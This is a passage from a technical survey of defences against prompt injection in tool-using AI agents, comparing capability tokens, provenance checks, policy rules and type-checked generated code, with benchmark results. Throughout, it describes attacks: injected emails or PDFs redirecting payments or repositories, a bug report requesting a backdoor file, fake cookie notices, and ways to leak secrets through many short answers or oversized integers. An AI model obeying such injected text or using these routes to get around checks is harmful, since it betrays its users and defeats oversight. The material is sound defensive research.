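A CaMeL tag restricts what a program may do with a value, whereas a capability in the older sense gives its holder a right, such as permission to send mail to the manager. A program that loses such a capability can do less, but if a tracker loses a tag and treats the value as trusted, the program may be able to do more.

Tokens and conventional access lists can describe the same permissions. An access list belongs to a resource and names the agents that may use it, while a token belongs to an agent and names the resource. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) argues that tokens suit systems where agents come and go and pass work to each other, because nobody has to keep updating a central list. It also recommends keeping the secret signing keys in a separate module, so that they never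 appear in the model's input and the model can't be tricked into revealing them.

AgentCap, a November 2026 design by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, applies the older sense to individual tool calls. It sits between an agent and its MCP tools. The agent has no standing permission to use them and must get a token for each action:

1. The model proposes a call and declares an intent, such as paying a bill.
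2. A policy engine written in ordinary code makes seven checks. Two concern the agent, which must not be suspended and must have a high enough trust score. Three concern the request: the tool must be on a list, the policy must permit it for the declared intent, and protected arguments must have an acceptable origin. The other two concern the session, where the agent must already have any prerequisite tokens and must not acquire a forbidden combination.
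3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token for that agent and session. It specifies an action, a resource, an expiry time and a budget, which is the number of calls allowed.
4. A gateway in front of the tool verifies the token and forwards the call.

In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must first have a token for checking the balance. The recipient is a protected argument, so AgentCap refuses any recipient that appears only in untrusted content, but the payment can go ahead if the user's request names the same recipient. This check needs no special interpreter, because AgentCap records which values came from which source and looks for them in later calls. The declared intent is much weaker evidence, since a model compromised by prompt injection can declare whatever the policy accepts.

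An agent can pass a token to another agent in the same session, but only with the same or less authority. Suppose the original token has action a, resource r, budget b, expiry time e and remaining delegation depth d, which limits how many more times agents can pass it on. The new token's values, marked with a prime, must satisfy

a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d.

A supervisor with permission for three payments could give a worker permission for one, but not for four or for a different account. The gateway verifies every link in the chain back to the original token. The inequalities compare each child only with its parent, so the system must separately prevent two workers from each spending the supervisor's full budget. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) implements similar shrinking tokens in about 160 lines of Python, so the core mechanism can be small enough to review.

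The trust score seems less useful. It starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused call or other anomaly, and the sample policy requires 0.8 for payments. A single refusal would lower it to 0.56 and stop all payments. Each normal outcome closes only 1% of the remaining gap to 1, so returning to 0.8 would take 79 of them. An attacker could therefore block payments by triggering one refused call, even without being able to steal money.

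Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another set of injection attacks. Success rates in the table are percentages.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, before → after | User tasks completed under attack, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6 → 5.1 | 73.6 → 74.9 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2 → 0.0 | 75.7 → 75.0 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2 → 8.6 | 74.1 → 62.2 |
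| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0 → 0.0 | 73.0 → 65.4 |

When there were no attacks, AgentCap reduced task completion by 3 to 12 percentage points. The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o either aimed only to change the text of the answer, used arguments the policy didn't protect, or arrived through fields it didn't label. Each result comes from a single run. The researchers finalized the policies before testing, but had access to the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote them. Writing policies would be harder for a developer whose users can ask for anything. The checks took less than 0.2 milliseconds.

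### Deriving authority from the user's request

AgentCap relies on a developer to decide in advance what each tool may do. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead derives an agent's authority from the user's authenticated request. This authority covers particular resources, arguments and purposes, and text from a model or a web page can't create or widen it.

Li and colleagues argue that the check has to happen just before each call, because reviewing an agent's components beforehand may not reveal the danger. They describe a mail skill, a reusable package of code and instructions, whose code always calls `send_email(body)`. A safe version and a malicious version can share this code and differ only in their instructions, with the first telling the model to fill in a template and the second telling it to copy a password into the body. The difference shows only once there is a message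 to inspect.

PACE first freezes the call's arguments so that nothing can change them after they are checked. It then compares them with values seen earlier and builds a graph of where they may have come from. It checks for a path from untrusted or secret data to a harmful effect, and separately checks whether the user's request authorises the call's effects. The comparison detects exact copies and certain encodings, but misses paraphrases, translations and values split into pieces.

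The authority check was far more useful than the path check. With one model on a set of AgentDojo cases, either check alone reduced successful attacks from 37.4% to zero. The path check reduced completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the authority check reduced them only to 64.6%. On another benchmark, the path check found something to cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, another example of over-tainting.

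The version that Li and colleagues tested therefore restores a call blocked by the path check if the authority check approves it. This makes PACE usable, but their proof that no recorded path remains doesn't cover the restored calls. Across eight benchmarks and three models, PACE had the lowest attack success in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. A limited search for attacks tailored to the defence succeeded against none of 30 targets, compared with 21 without a defence.

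A September 2026 proposal by Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, divides authority more finely. In their system, IntentCap, each field of a permission belongs to one of four sources:

- The user's request supplies the goal, the permitted destinations and any approvals.
- Workflow instructions, such as a skill's procedure, supply the steps.
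- Tool descriptions supply the form of the call.
- Files, tool results and other data met during the task supply observed values.

Suppose a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report the results as an issue in the repository `org/proj`. The PDFs can influence the text of the issue. If hidden text in one of them names `attacker/repo`, a model may propose that repository, but ordinary code rejects it because the name isn't in the user's request. The same rule catches innocent mistakes, such as a model reading a table heading as the repository name.

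Keeping the sources separate seems to matter a great deal. IntentCap accepted no unsafe action in 3,746 security-sensitive events that Zheng and colleagues replayed from existing benchmarks. When they merged the four sources into one trusted source, the checker accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. They leave live attacks, attempts to fool the labelling and speed measurements to future work.

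### Rules on tool names and arguments

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is simpler to add to an existing agent. A policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow `send_slack_msg` only when the recipient is `alice`. Forbidding rules take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. Developers can build it into the agent as a library or run it as a proxy, a separate program through which all tool calls pass.

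A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, so the model proposes allowing the tools for reading mail and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the next policy restricts posts to that name.

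Ordinary code decides what happens to each proposal. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, which is software for deciding logical questions, checks whether an updated policy would allow any new call. If it would, the update needs approval from a person or a preset rule. An injected email that persuades the model to add `send_email` would trigger a request for approval. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

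Progent's guarantee is limited because it doesn't track where an argument came from. In the example with Bob's address, the first policy might allow mail to any recipient because nobody knows the address yet. A hostile email could then make the policy model restrict `send_email` to the attacker's address. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so Progent would apply it automatically, and the reminder would go to the attacker. CaMeL would block the call because of the address's tag, and AgentCap would block it because the address appeared only in untrusted text.

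Writing policies is also difficult. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when they write Progent's policies by hand, and that automatic updates still depend on a model ignoring malicious instructions. The solver reduces that dependence, but only if the approver rejects bad requests. In their AgentDojo comparison, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao found that Progent's generated policies often blocked legitimate calls whose arguments the model hadn't predicted. They wrote AgentCap's policies by hand, so part of its advantage may come from the extra human work.

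### Rebuilding the agent or adding a gateway

CaMeL requires a new kind of agent, whereas the other systems mainly add checks around an existing one.

| System | What sets the limits | How it traces an argument | What a developer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | A policy function for each tool | Follows it through the program | A new planner and interpreter |
| AgentCap | Tokens issued under a written policy | Matches protected values with earlier text | A wrapper and gateway for the tools |
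| PACE | Authority derived from the user's request | Matches values and some encodings | A check at each tool and descriptions of its effects |
| IntentCap | Permissions with one source for each field | Requires a copy from the permitted source | Checks at the tools and in the operating system |
| Progent | Rules on tool names and arguments | Does not trace it | A library or proxy |

Narisetty and colleagues suggest that systems like Progent also take into account where arguments came from. They note, however, that a gateway receives the data that enters the model and the call that comes out, but can't observe how the model turned one into the other. AgentCap and PACE work around this by matching values.

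Matching works well for email addresses, account numbers and repository names, because they become useless if a model rewords them. It works badly for secrets in ordinary prose, which a model can reword without changing their meaning. CaMeL handles both kinds of data because its interpreter tags the quarantined model's answer with the restrictions on everything that model read.

For an agent already in use, a gateway is a sensible first step. It should block tools the task doesn't need and protect every argument that determines where money or data goes. It also suits work whose next step depends on what the agent has just read, as with the tasks in Alice's email. But the gateway must be the only way to reach the tools. A coding agent with a shell and the user's passwords can bypass it, so that agent also needs a sandbox.

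Rebuilding makes more sense for a new assistant that reads strangers' messages, handles confidential data and performs predictable tasks. The Project X request fits this description. The interpreter can track private information into the summary, which a gateway can't do reliably.

A new system can also use both. If CaMeL's interpreter needed a short-lived token for each tool call, a mistake in its tracking would expose only the actions those tokens allowed. The token service would have to base the tokens' limits on the user's request or a fixed policy, because a service that relied on the interpreter for those limits would repeat the interpreter's mistakes.

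## Checking generated code with types before it runs

CaMeL's interpreter blocks a forbidden call only when the running program reaches it. By then the program may already have sent a message or changed a file. The alternative is to check the whole program before any of it runs. The model writes its actions as code, the developer expresses the policy as types, and a compiler rejects any code that doesn't fit those types. Several systems from 2026 apply Denning and Denning's idea of checking programs in the compiler to code a model has just written.

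### Types, side effects and purity

A type describes a kind of value, such as `Int` for whole numbers or `String` for text. Functions have types too. A function that counts the characters in a text has type `String -> Int` because it takes text and returns a whole number. If a program passes a date to this function, the compiler rejects the program without running it.

In most languages, a function's type covers only its input and its result. A function of type `String -> Int` could count the characters and also email the text to a stranger. Anything a function does besides computing its result, such as writing a file, sending a request or printing to the screen, is a side effect. A pure function has no side effects, so it can safely work on a secret. The secret affects only the function's result, and a system that controls the result also controls the secret.

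Some languages show side effects in types. In Haskell, operations that read files or use the network have an `IO` type, and any code that performs them must have one too. With capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, a function's type also lists the resources the function may use.

### A wrapper for secrets

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system built at EPFL. An agent connects to TACIT through MCP and sends it short Scala programs instead of making separate tool calls. TACIT runs a program only if it compiles; otherwise, the model receives the compiler's errors and can try again. The programs can reach files, other software and the network only through TACIT's library.

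The library represents each permission as a capability in Hardy's sense, held in an ordinary program variable. Sensitive data arrives in a wrapper called `Classified`, which the agent's code can't open. The code can only give a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which applies the function to the contents and wraps the result. `map` accepts only pure functions:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
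  val notes  = access("notes.txt")
  val secret = readClassified("secrets/key.txt")

  secret.map(s => s.trim)          // accepted
  secret.map(s => notes.write(s))  // rejected
}
```

The first function removes spaces around the secret. It uses no capability, so its type is `String -> String`, and `map` accepts it. The second function would copy the secret into an ordinary file, which the agent could then read. Its type is `String ->{notes} Unit`. The braces list the capabilities it uses, and `Unit` means it returns nothing useful. Since `map` requires a function that uses no capabilities, the compiler reports a mismatch. TACIT then doesn't run any of the program, even the harmless first function.

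The check also rejects some safe code. A function that only prints "done" would reveal nothing about the secret, but `map` would reject it because printing needs a capability.

An agent usually needs to do more with a document than trim spaces, so TACIT provides a `chat` function that sends wrapped text to a second model, which the user trusts, and wraps the reply. When the agent prints wrapped data, the user sees the contents but the agent's model receives only `Classified(****)`. This resembles the dual-LLM pattern, except that the agent's model is the untrusted one. Odersky and colleagues assume that the agent's model may be cooperating with an attacker and that the user's request may itself be hostile.

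### Permissions that expire, and features the code may not use

In the example above, `requestFileSystem` gives the code inside its braces access to one folder. The access should end with the closing brace, but a program might try to keep it:

```scala
val later = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  () => access("report.txt").read()
}
```

This code returns a function that would read the report later, after the permission had expired. The function's type has to list the file-system capability, which doesn't exist outside the braces, so the compiler rejects the program. The same check also catches mistakes, as when a model in one of the EPFL tests tried to return a list of file handles from such a block.

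These guarantees would fail if a program could mislead the compiler. The language's documentation, in Scala's *Safe Mode*, describes a restricted form of Scala for untrusted code. It forbids:

- type conversions and pattern matches that the compiler can't verify, which could disguise a file-writing function as a pure one
- the `caps.unsafe` module, which contains deliberate exceptions to capture checking
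- annotations that switch off a check
- reflection, which finds and calls code by name while the program runs
- compiling without capture checking or without tracking changes to stored data
- shared objects and library code that are not themselves safe

Safe mode allows exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, because almost any operation can cause one. An error message can contain a secret, so the software running the program has to catch the exception.

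### An agent that can cite only real records

As well as keeping secrets from leaking by enforcing purity, types can block unapproved data from getting in, which is closer to what a defence against prompt injection needs. The main example in *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) is an agent that writes bibliographies using only records from DBLP, a database of computer science papers.

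An agent that can run any code could invent a record and write it to the file. A tool that fetches a record and saves it in one step would prevent this, but the model then couldn't use code to sort or filter the records first. Zhou and colleagues, who work at the University of California San Diego, built a Haskell system called ELBA that allows both. The developer defines two types:

- `Trusted Bib` is a record from DBLP. Only the developer's library can create one, and the function that adds records to the file accepts nothing else.
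- `BibIO` marks programs that use only the library's three operations, which search DBLP, fetch a record and add a record to the file. The model's program must have this type. It may include any pure computation, but Haskell's ordinary file-writing function has type `IO` and doesn't fit.

In a test of 100 requests, this agent, using Claude Sonnet 5, wrote 925 citations, all with the correct authors, year and DOI. An ordinary agent with web search made errors in 19 of 1,002 citations. It wrote them from search results and memory, so the test partly shows the benefit of copying records from a database. The types can't ensure that a genuine record is relevant to the request.

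A program in ELBA can call the model again. For example, the first program might search DBLP, look at one result and pass it to a new call, which decides whether to refine the search. Since this call sits inside a `BibIO` program, the code it generates must also have type `BibIO`. A program can give its sub-agents a stricter type but not a looser one. The agent can therefore change its plan after reading data and still be bound by the policy. CaMeL's planner can't change its plan after reading data.

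ELBA can also reuse security libraries written for ordinary programs. Zhou and colleagues added information-flow control with LIO, an established Haskell library. LIO gives each computation a current label, which works like the history's label in FIDES. Its `toLabeled` function runs a sub-agent separately and returns a labelled result that the main agent can pass on without reading. Unlike a quarantined model, this sub-agent may use tools, because LIO checks each call against what the sub-agent has read.

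LIO makes those checks while the program runs, so the types only guarantee that the model's code can't bypass LIO. File access in ELBA and TACIT works similarly. The compiler ensures that the code holds a permission for some folder, but the library must check where a path leads, since links can point outside the folder. *The LLMbda Calculus* goes further, with a small language for agents that tracks every label at run time.

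### Filling a gap in a running program

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) puts model-written code inside an ordinary Scala program. A developer writes a call such as `agent[Int]("...")`, known as a typed hole, which the model must fill with code that produces an integer. When the program reaches the hole, LACUNA compiles the model's code as if the developer had written it there, so the code can use only the variables, functions and capabilities available at that point.

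In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an account has a balance of 100, and the model's code subtracts 50 and then returns a sentence where the hole requires a number. In Python, the subtraction would happen before the error appeared. LACUNA rejects the code before any of it runs, so the balance stays at 100. This protects only against errors the compiler can find. Code that compiles can still stop halfway, for instance because a server doesn't respond.

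LACUNA also makes `Classified` more flexible. In TACIT, the agent must write the function passed to `map` without seeing the secret. LACUNA lets that function contain a hole that a trusted local model fills with code suited to the secret after reading it. The compiler still requires the generated code to be pure.

### What typed code costs in completed tasks

Scala's capture checking is new, and models' training data contains little code that uses it. Both EPFL groups tested whether this hurts performance by comparing typed code with ordinary tool calls on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The table gives percentages for the benchmark's retail tasks.

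| System and model | Tasks completed with tool calls | Tasks completed with typed code | Code rejected by the compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| TACIT, gpt-oss-120b | 53.3 | 57.0 | 0.3 |
| TACIT, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.1 | 77.5 | 0.3 |
| TACIT, DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6 | 75.5 | 1.6 |
| LACUNA, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80.9 | 58.8 | 22.4 |
| LACUNA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 52.6 | 43.9 | 3.2 |

TACIT's results for airline tasks were similar, with gains of 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points and up to 7.9% of programs rejected. After a rejection, the model usually needed only one or two more attempts. Odersky and colleagues suggest that models benefit from the compiler's error messages and from tools that return typed records. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software faults for agents to fix, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it. The customer-service tools in these tests returned unwrapped data,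 so the results show the effect of writing Scala but not of hiding data from the model.

LACUNA did worse than tool calling on τ²-bench. Across all four groups of tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 76.0% with typed holes and 90.0% with tool calls, a result Zhao and colleagues describe as "on par". Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 29.1% with typed holes and 33.2% with tool calls. On telecom tasks, the compiler rejected 89% of Gemini's code, and most turns made no progress. Both are small, cheap models and ran with reasoning switched off, so stronger ones would probably do better.

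Zhao and colleagues also tried LACUNA on 830 difficult research questions from BrowseComp-Plus, but did not compare it with a tool-calling baseline. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 27.1% correctly, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 26.2% and GPT-5.4 mini 9.2%. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the generated code. About 400 further tests of the compiler, with no model involved, all gave the expected result.

ELBA's models usually wrote Haskell that compiled. The compiler rejected an average of 0.13 programs per run, and only 7 of 2,688 runs failed because the model never produced a valid program.

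### Attacks on the three systems

Odersky and colleagues tested TACIT's wrapper on a software project with a folder of API keys and classified documents. They paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 injections, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for secrets directly or posed as someone with authority. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 revealed a secret in any of the 131 trials. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. Only 3 of these 13 leaks came from injections, all with MiniMax, so the experiment is mainly evidence about hostile users.

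The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful in these trials. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the ordinary tasks with it and 83.3% without, perhaps because the unprotected version often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection. MiniMax completed 90.0% with the wrapper and 88.3% without.

Both EPFL groups also ran AgentDojo with two models from CaMeL's original evaluation. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in each setting and the number of successful attacks out of roughly 950. CaMeL's figures come from its designers.

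| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8 | 53.8 | 48.6 | 1.4 | 0 |
| | TACIT | 56.9 | 50.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 | 0 |
| | LACUNA | 63.2 | 56.3 | 42.9 | 63.6 | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5 | 81.4 | 68.6 | 74.3 | 1 |
| | TACIT | 59.0 | 52.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 1 |
| | LACUNA | 66.0 | 55.5 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 1 |

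Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's task completion comparable to CaMeL's. That is roughly true with Gemini, except on travel tasks, where CaMeL failed almost completely. But with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed far fewer workspace and Slack tasks than CaMeL. The one attack counted against TACIT was harmless, because the agent booked the right hotel and quoted its reviews, which included the attacker's recommendation for another hotel.

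The purity rule may have contributed little to TACIT's results here. In the published interface for these tests, functions such as `sendMoney` require no capability, so the compiler apparently treats them as pure. The model's instructions also mention side effects inside `map`. The main protection probably came from the wrapper, which kept emails and web pages out of the planning model's input.

Zhou and colleagues compared ELBA with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks, using Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 tasks, depending on the model, and CaMeL completed 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. ELBA took about three times as long because it calls the model again after reading data. The two systems enforced different policies, which may explain part of the gap in completed tasks.

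All four models resisted all 105 attacks on both systems, even with policies off, so these attacks couldn't test the policies. The researchers then simulated a complete compromise. Whenever a sub-agent received text containing an injection, they replaced its task with the attacker's text. Across 735 runs per model, between 16% and 42% of the injections succeeded without policies, and none did with them. The policies also blocked legitimate work, reducing the share of tasks completed from 67–76% to 40–48%.

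This is better evidence than the standard attacks provide, because the result with policies enabled doesn't depend on a model noticing the injection. But the attacks pursued AgentDojo's five fixed goals, and an attacker who had studied the policy might choose a goal it permits.

### What people still have to get right

These designs don't require trust in the model that writes the code, but they all require trust in the compiler, the libraries and whoever wrote the policy. Scala's documentation describes capture checking as "still highly experimental and unstable". According to the project's code repository (lampepfl's *TACIT*), TACIT enforced the safe-mode rules in March 2026 by searching programs for forbidden patterns, which is weaker than having the compiler enforce them. A later version also turns on the compiler's safe mode by default.

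Library code sometimes needs features that safe mode forbids. A programmer can mark such code `@assumeSafe`, and the compiler then lets agents call it without checking the code itself. Scala's documentation gives the example of a mail function that asks the user to confirm each message. If the function's author forgot the confirmation, programs that called it would still compile.

TACIT's `chat` function depends on a similar promise. The compiler treats the function as pure, although the function sends the secret to another model. If an administrator connects `chat` to an outside provider that keeps its inputs, the secret leaves the organisation and the compiler reports no error.

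TACIT, like a gateway, must be the agent's only way to act, so its repository recommends disabling the built-in file, shell and web tools of products such as Claude Code. If TACIT lets a program start other software, the types can't control what that software does, so Odersky and colleagues recommend a short list of permitted commands and a sandbox.

The reusable part of TACIT is about 1,000 lines of Scala, and the typed descriptions of the tools for each τ²-bench setting take a few hundred more. Models can help write these descriptions, but choosing the types is harder. The software company VirtusLab points out in *Safe Scala* that an agent becomes much less useful if developers classify too much of its data. Developers must also provide a permitted way to make every legitimate use of a secret. For example, newer versions of TACIT let an agent log in to an approved website with a password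 it can't read.

### Hostile text can still steer an agent within its permissions

TACIT's agent reads unclassified files and web pages directly, so an injection in one of them can influence what the agent does next. The types only limit which actions the agent can take. If it may edit a project's source code, an injection could cause it to add a security flaw, and the program that makes the edit would still compile. Zhao and colleagues accept the same limitation for LACUNA, where an attacker can misuse any permission that the task requires.

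The `Classified` wrapper protects secrecy but not integrity. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of the project's more recent documentation, warns that an agent can overwrite classified files with any content. If one of these files is the list of keys accepted for login to the computer, an injection could add the attacker's key. TACIT has a setting that makes classified files read-only, but it is off by default.

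More specific types can prevent some of this. For the Project X request, a mail function that accepts any text as an address would also accept the attacker's. A developer could instead copy the DBLP example and create a `Recipient` type that only a search of the company directory can produce:

```scala
def findColleague(name: String): Recipient
def sendSummary(to: Recipient, body: Classified[String]): Unit
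```

An address from the stranger's email is a `String`, so a program that sent the summary there wouldn't compile. If the emails arrive wrapped, the planning model can't read the stranger's instructions. A program that sent a misleading summary would still compile, because false and accurate summaries have the same type. If the developer left the emails unwrapped, the stranger's instructions could also cause the planning model to look up the wrong colleague, and the program would still compile.

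## Tasks these designs rule out, and controlled exceptions

The defences described so far stop untrusted data from determining an agent's actions, but sometimes the user wants the data to determine them. A planner without access to the data can't complete such a task, which Costa and colleagues call data dependent. In the notation used earlier for data-independent tasks, ⋂ S(d) = ∅, which means that no single sequence of tool calls and final answer works for every state of the data. A call that passes on a variable must count as the same call whatever the variable contains, because otherwise even forwarding an email would be data dependent.

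### When the data has to decide

In one of their examples, a user asks an assistant to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The assistant must call `read_emails` and then `set_event` if somebody has asked to meet on Friday at 3pm, but stop after `read_emails` if nobody has. No fixed sequence of calls works for both mailboxes, and a planner that receives only the variable name `#read_emails_0` cannot tell which sequence to use. Narisetty and colleagues use almost the same request, "if it's a meeting request, add it to my calendar", to show where clean separation fails.

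A planner that writes programs, like CaMeL's, can handle this request with an `if` statement that covers both outcomes. The quarantined model's answer determines whether the program creates an event, and the planner never receives that answer or needs it.

That approach fails when the agent has to read the data to know what to do. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app. The tasks might include a payment, a hotel booking or a message to a colleague, and no planner can write a branch for every possible task. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from data.

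Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's 97 tasks by hand and found about 20 to be data dependent. The share was 5% for workspace tasks and 10% for travel, but 43% for Slack and 44% for banking, where users often ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions.

To complete such tasks, a system has to make exceptions to its own rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes two established kinds. Endorsement lets selected untrusted data count as trusted for a defined purpose, and declassification permits a specified release of secret data. In the safest exceptions, ordinary code limits what the planner can learn or do, so no human judgement is needed.

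### Answers from a short list

To handle the meeting request, the planner needs to know only whether a request exists. FIDES can get this fact from a quarantined model whose answer must fit a type that the planner has chosen:

```
read_emails(number=3)
query_llm(prompt="Is there a meeting request?",
          input=#read_emails_0, output="bool")
inspect(#query_llm_0)
query_llm(prompt="Extract the event details",
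          input=#read_emails_0, output="dict(event_details)")
set_event(#query_llm_1)
```

The `inspect` call shows the planner a yes/no answer to whether somebody wants to meet, but no email text. The quarantined model then extracts the date, time and participants, and the planner passes these to the calendar without seeing them.

Costa and colleagues add an answer's type to its label and order the types by how much information they can carry:

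bool ⊑ enum["a", "b", "c"] ⊑ string

A yes/no answer based on a stranger's email is still untrusted, but its label also records that it is only a yes or a no. A policy can allow the calendar call after the planner reads such an answer and refuse it after the planner reads untrusted text. In effect, the policy endorses short answers automatically.

An attacker who fully controls an answer with n possible values can pass at most log₂ n bits to the planner.

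| Answer | Possible values | Bits the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| One of eight actions | 8 | 3 |
| A score from 0 to 10 | 11 | about 3.5 |
| One of 4,096 files | 4,096 | 12 |
| Free text | No fixed limit | No fixed limit |

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents for shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs built on this principle. Their quarantined model may return only numbers, yes/no answers and choices from a list the developer has vetted. Suppose a bug report describes a weak hash function and then asks for a new file called `backdoor.py`. The planner receives facts such as the file name, the line number and the type of bug, so the attacker can send the planner to the wrong file but can't ask it to create a new one. No attack succeeded in the three case studies.

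Jacob and colleagues limit the length of arrays so that nobody can encode text in a long series of numbers, but their integer type has no upper limit, so a single very long integer could encode the same text. A fixed range, like the scores from 0 to 10 that their shopping agent uses to rate reviews, prevents this.

An attacker can also combine many short answers. With k questions and n options each, the attacker controls k × log₂ n bits, so ten questions with eight options give 30 bits, or about a billion combinations. Secrets can leak in the same way, and fourteen well-chosen yes/no questions are enough to reveal a four-digit PIN. Labels don't track the total, because the join of two yes/no types is still a yes/no type, so the system needs a separate counter. When Foerster and colleagues let a FIDES planner open yes/no answers, they capped each task at 70 calls and each variable at five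 uses.

For some questions, even a one-bit answer can let an attacker do harm. If the planner asks whether a refund claim is valid, the attacker needs only a false "yes". *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls this judgment manipulation. The data sways a decision that the agent has to base on it, such as a review score or a ranking, without posing as an instruction. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading data from their threat model. Short answers therefore suit decisions where a wrong answer does little harm, such as whether to add an event to a calendar.

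The one-bit limit in the calendar example covers only the decision to create an event. An attacker can still choose the event's contents, including the participants. If the calendar sends invitations, the policy should check the participant list separately.

### Planning for a screen the planner cannot see

An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen after every click, so nearly everything it does seems to be data dependent. Foerster and colleagues kept the planner away from the screen by having it write a program for the states the screen is likely to be in. Their method, NOVA, repeats three steps throughout the program:

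1. Observe: a quarantined vision model describes the screen or lists what is on it.
2. Verify: a quarantined model compares the description with a guess in the plan, such as "a cookie notice is visible", and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. Act: the interpreter takes the branch for that answer, then clicks or types.

The only instruction for one task is "Browse the natural products database", with no description of what is on the screen. GPT-5's plan first checks whether the computer is showing a website, an empty search page or the desktop. It includes steps for opening a browser, dismissing cookie notices and using a site's own search box, with a general web search as a last resort. About half the steps in such plans are fallbacks that don't run.

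With these preparations, NOVA solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts using UI-TARS, a small vision model. A simpler version of the design without them solved 11.

Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on OSWorld, a benchmark that uses real desktop programs. The figure comes from 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved in one attempt without protection. The protected agent solved 62 of them within five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, on the first. Counting the best of five attempts is reasonable for changing a font size but not for sending an email, because it assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt and that the failures do no damage.

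The paper also reports that protection improved a small model's performance by up to 19%, but this again compares three attempts with protection to one without. On the first attempt, UI-TARS solved 51 of the 339 automatically scored tasks with protection and 60 without it. The design works, but less well than the headline figures suggest. It may improve with newer models, since the choice of planner mattered far more than the choice of vision model. On a set of 17 tasks, the system solved 12 with GPT-5 as the planner and 4 with the weakest planners.

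An average plan has about 24 branches that depend on a model's reading of the screen, so the branch steering described earlier is still possible. The `find` function also returns coordinates to click, which aren't restricted to a short list, so a fake cookie notice can work as an attack whenever the plan includes a step to dismiss one.

The damage an attacker can do depends on what the plan contains. An attacker can send the agent to a hostile website, or make the task fail, with one false answer about something that most plans look for. Redirecting a payment requires a plan that already makes a payment and at least two false answers that are consistent with each other. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something.

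Foerster and colleagues tried to catch false answers by having additional models compare them with the page's underlying structure or with the screenshot. The structure check caught the fake notices in six of ten runs and wrongly flagged four of 17 harmless tasks, while the screenshot check caught them in five runs and wrongly flagged three tasks. An attacker could also get past both checks by altering the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model picked the wrong link and gave a plausible reason for it.

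### Reading the data and giving up later actions

If a task requires more than an answer from a short list, the planner can open the variable and read the text, but this makes its context untrusted. An injection may then take over the planner, but the planner has already lost the permissions that the attacker would want.

This works best when the planner reads untrusted data last, because reading it too early removes permissions the planner still needs. In one of AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the user had named the channel to use, but the planner fetched the list of channels anyway. The list contained untrusted data, so the planner lost its permissions unnecessarily. In a banking task, the planner had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It judged the transactions by their amounts, which were trusted, without opening their untrusted descriptions, so it could still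 change the password.

A designer could also divide the work among several agents, so that only those that receive restricted data lose permissions. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this without a language model in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026). They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, divided the calls among five agents and marked some calls as sources of sensitive data. They then counted the calls that either introduced sensitive data or ran in an agent that had already received some.

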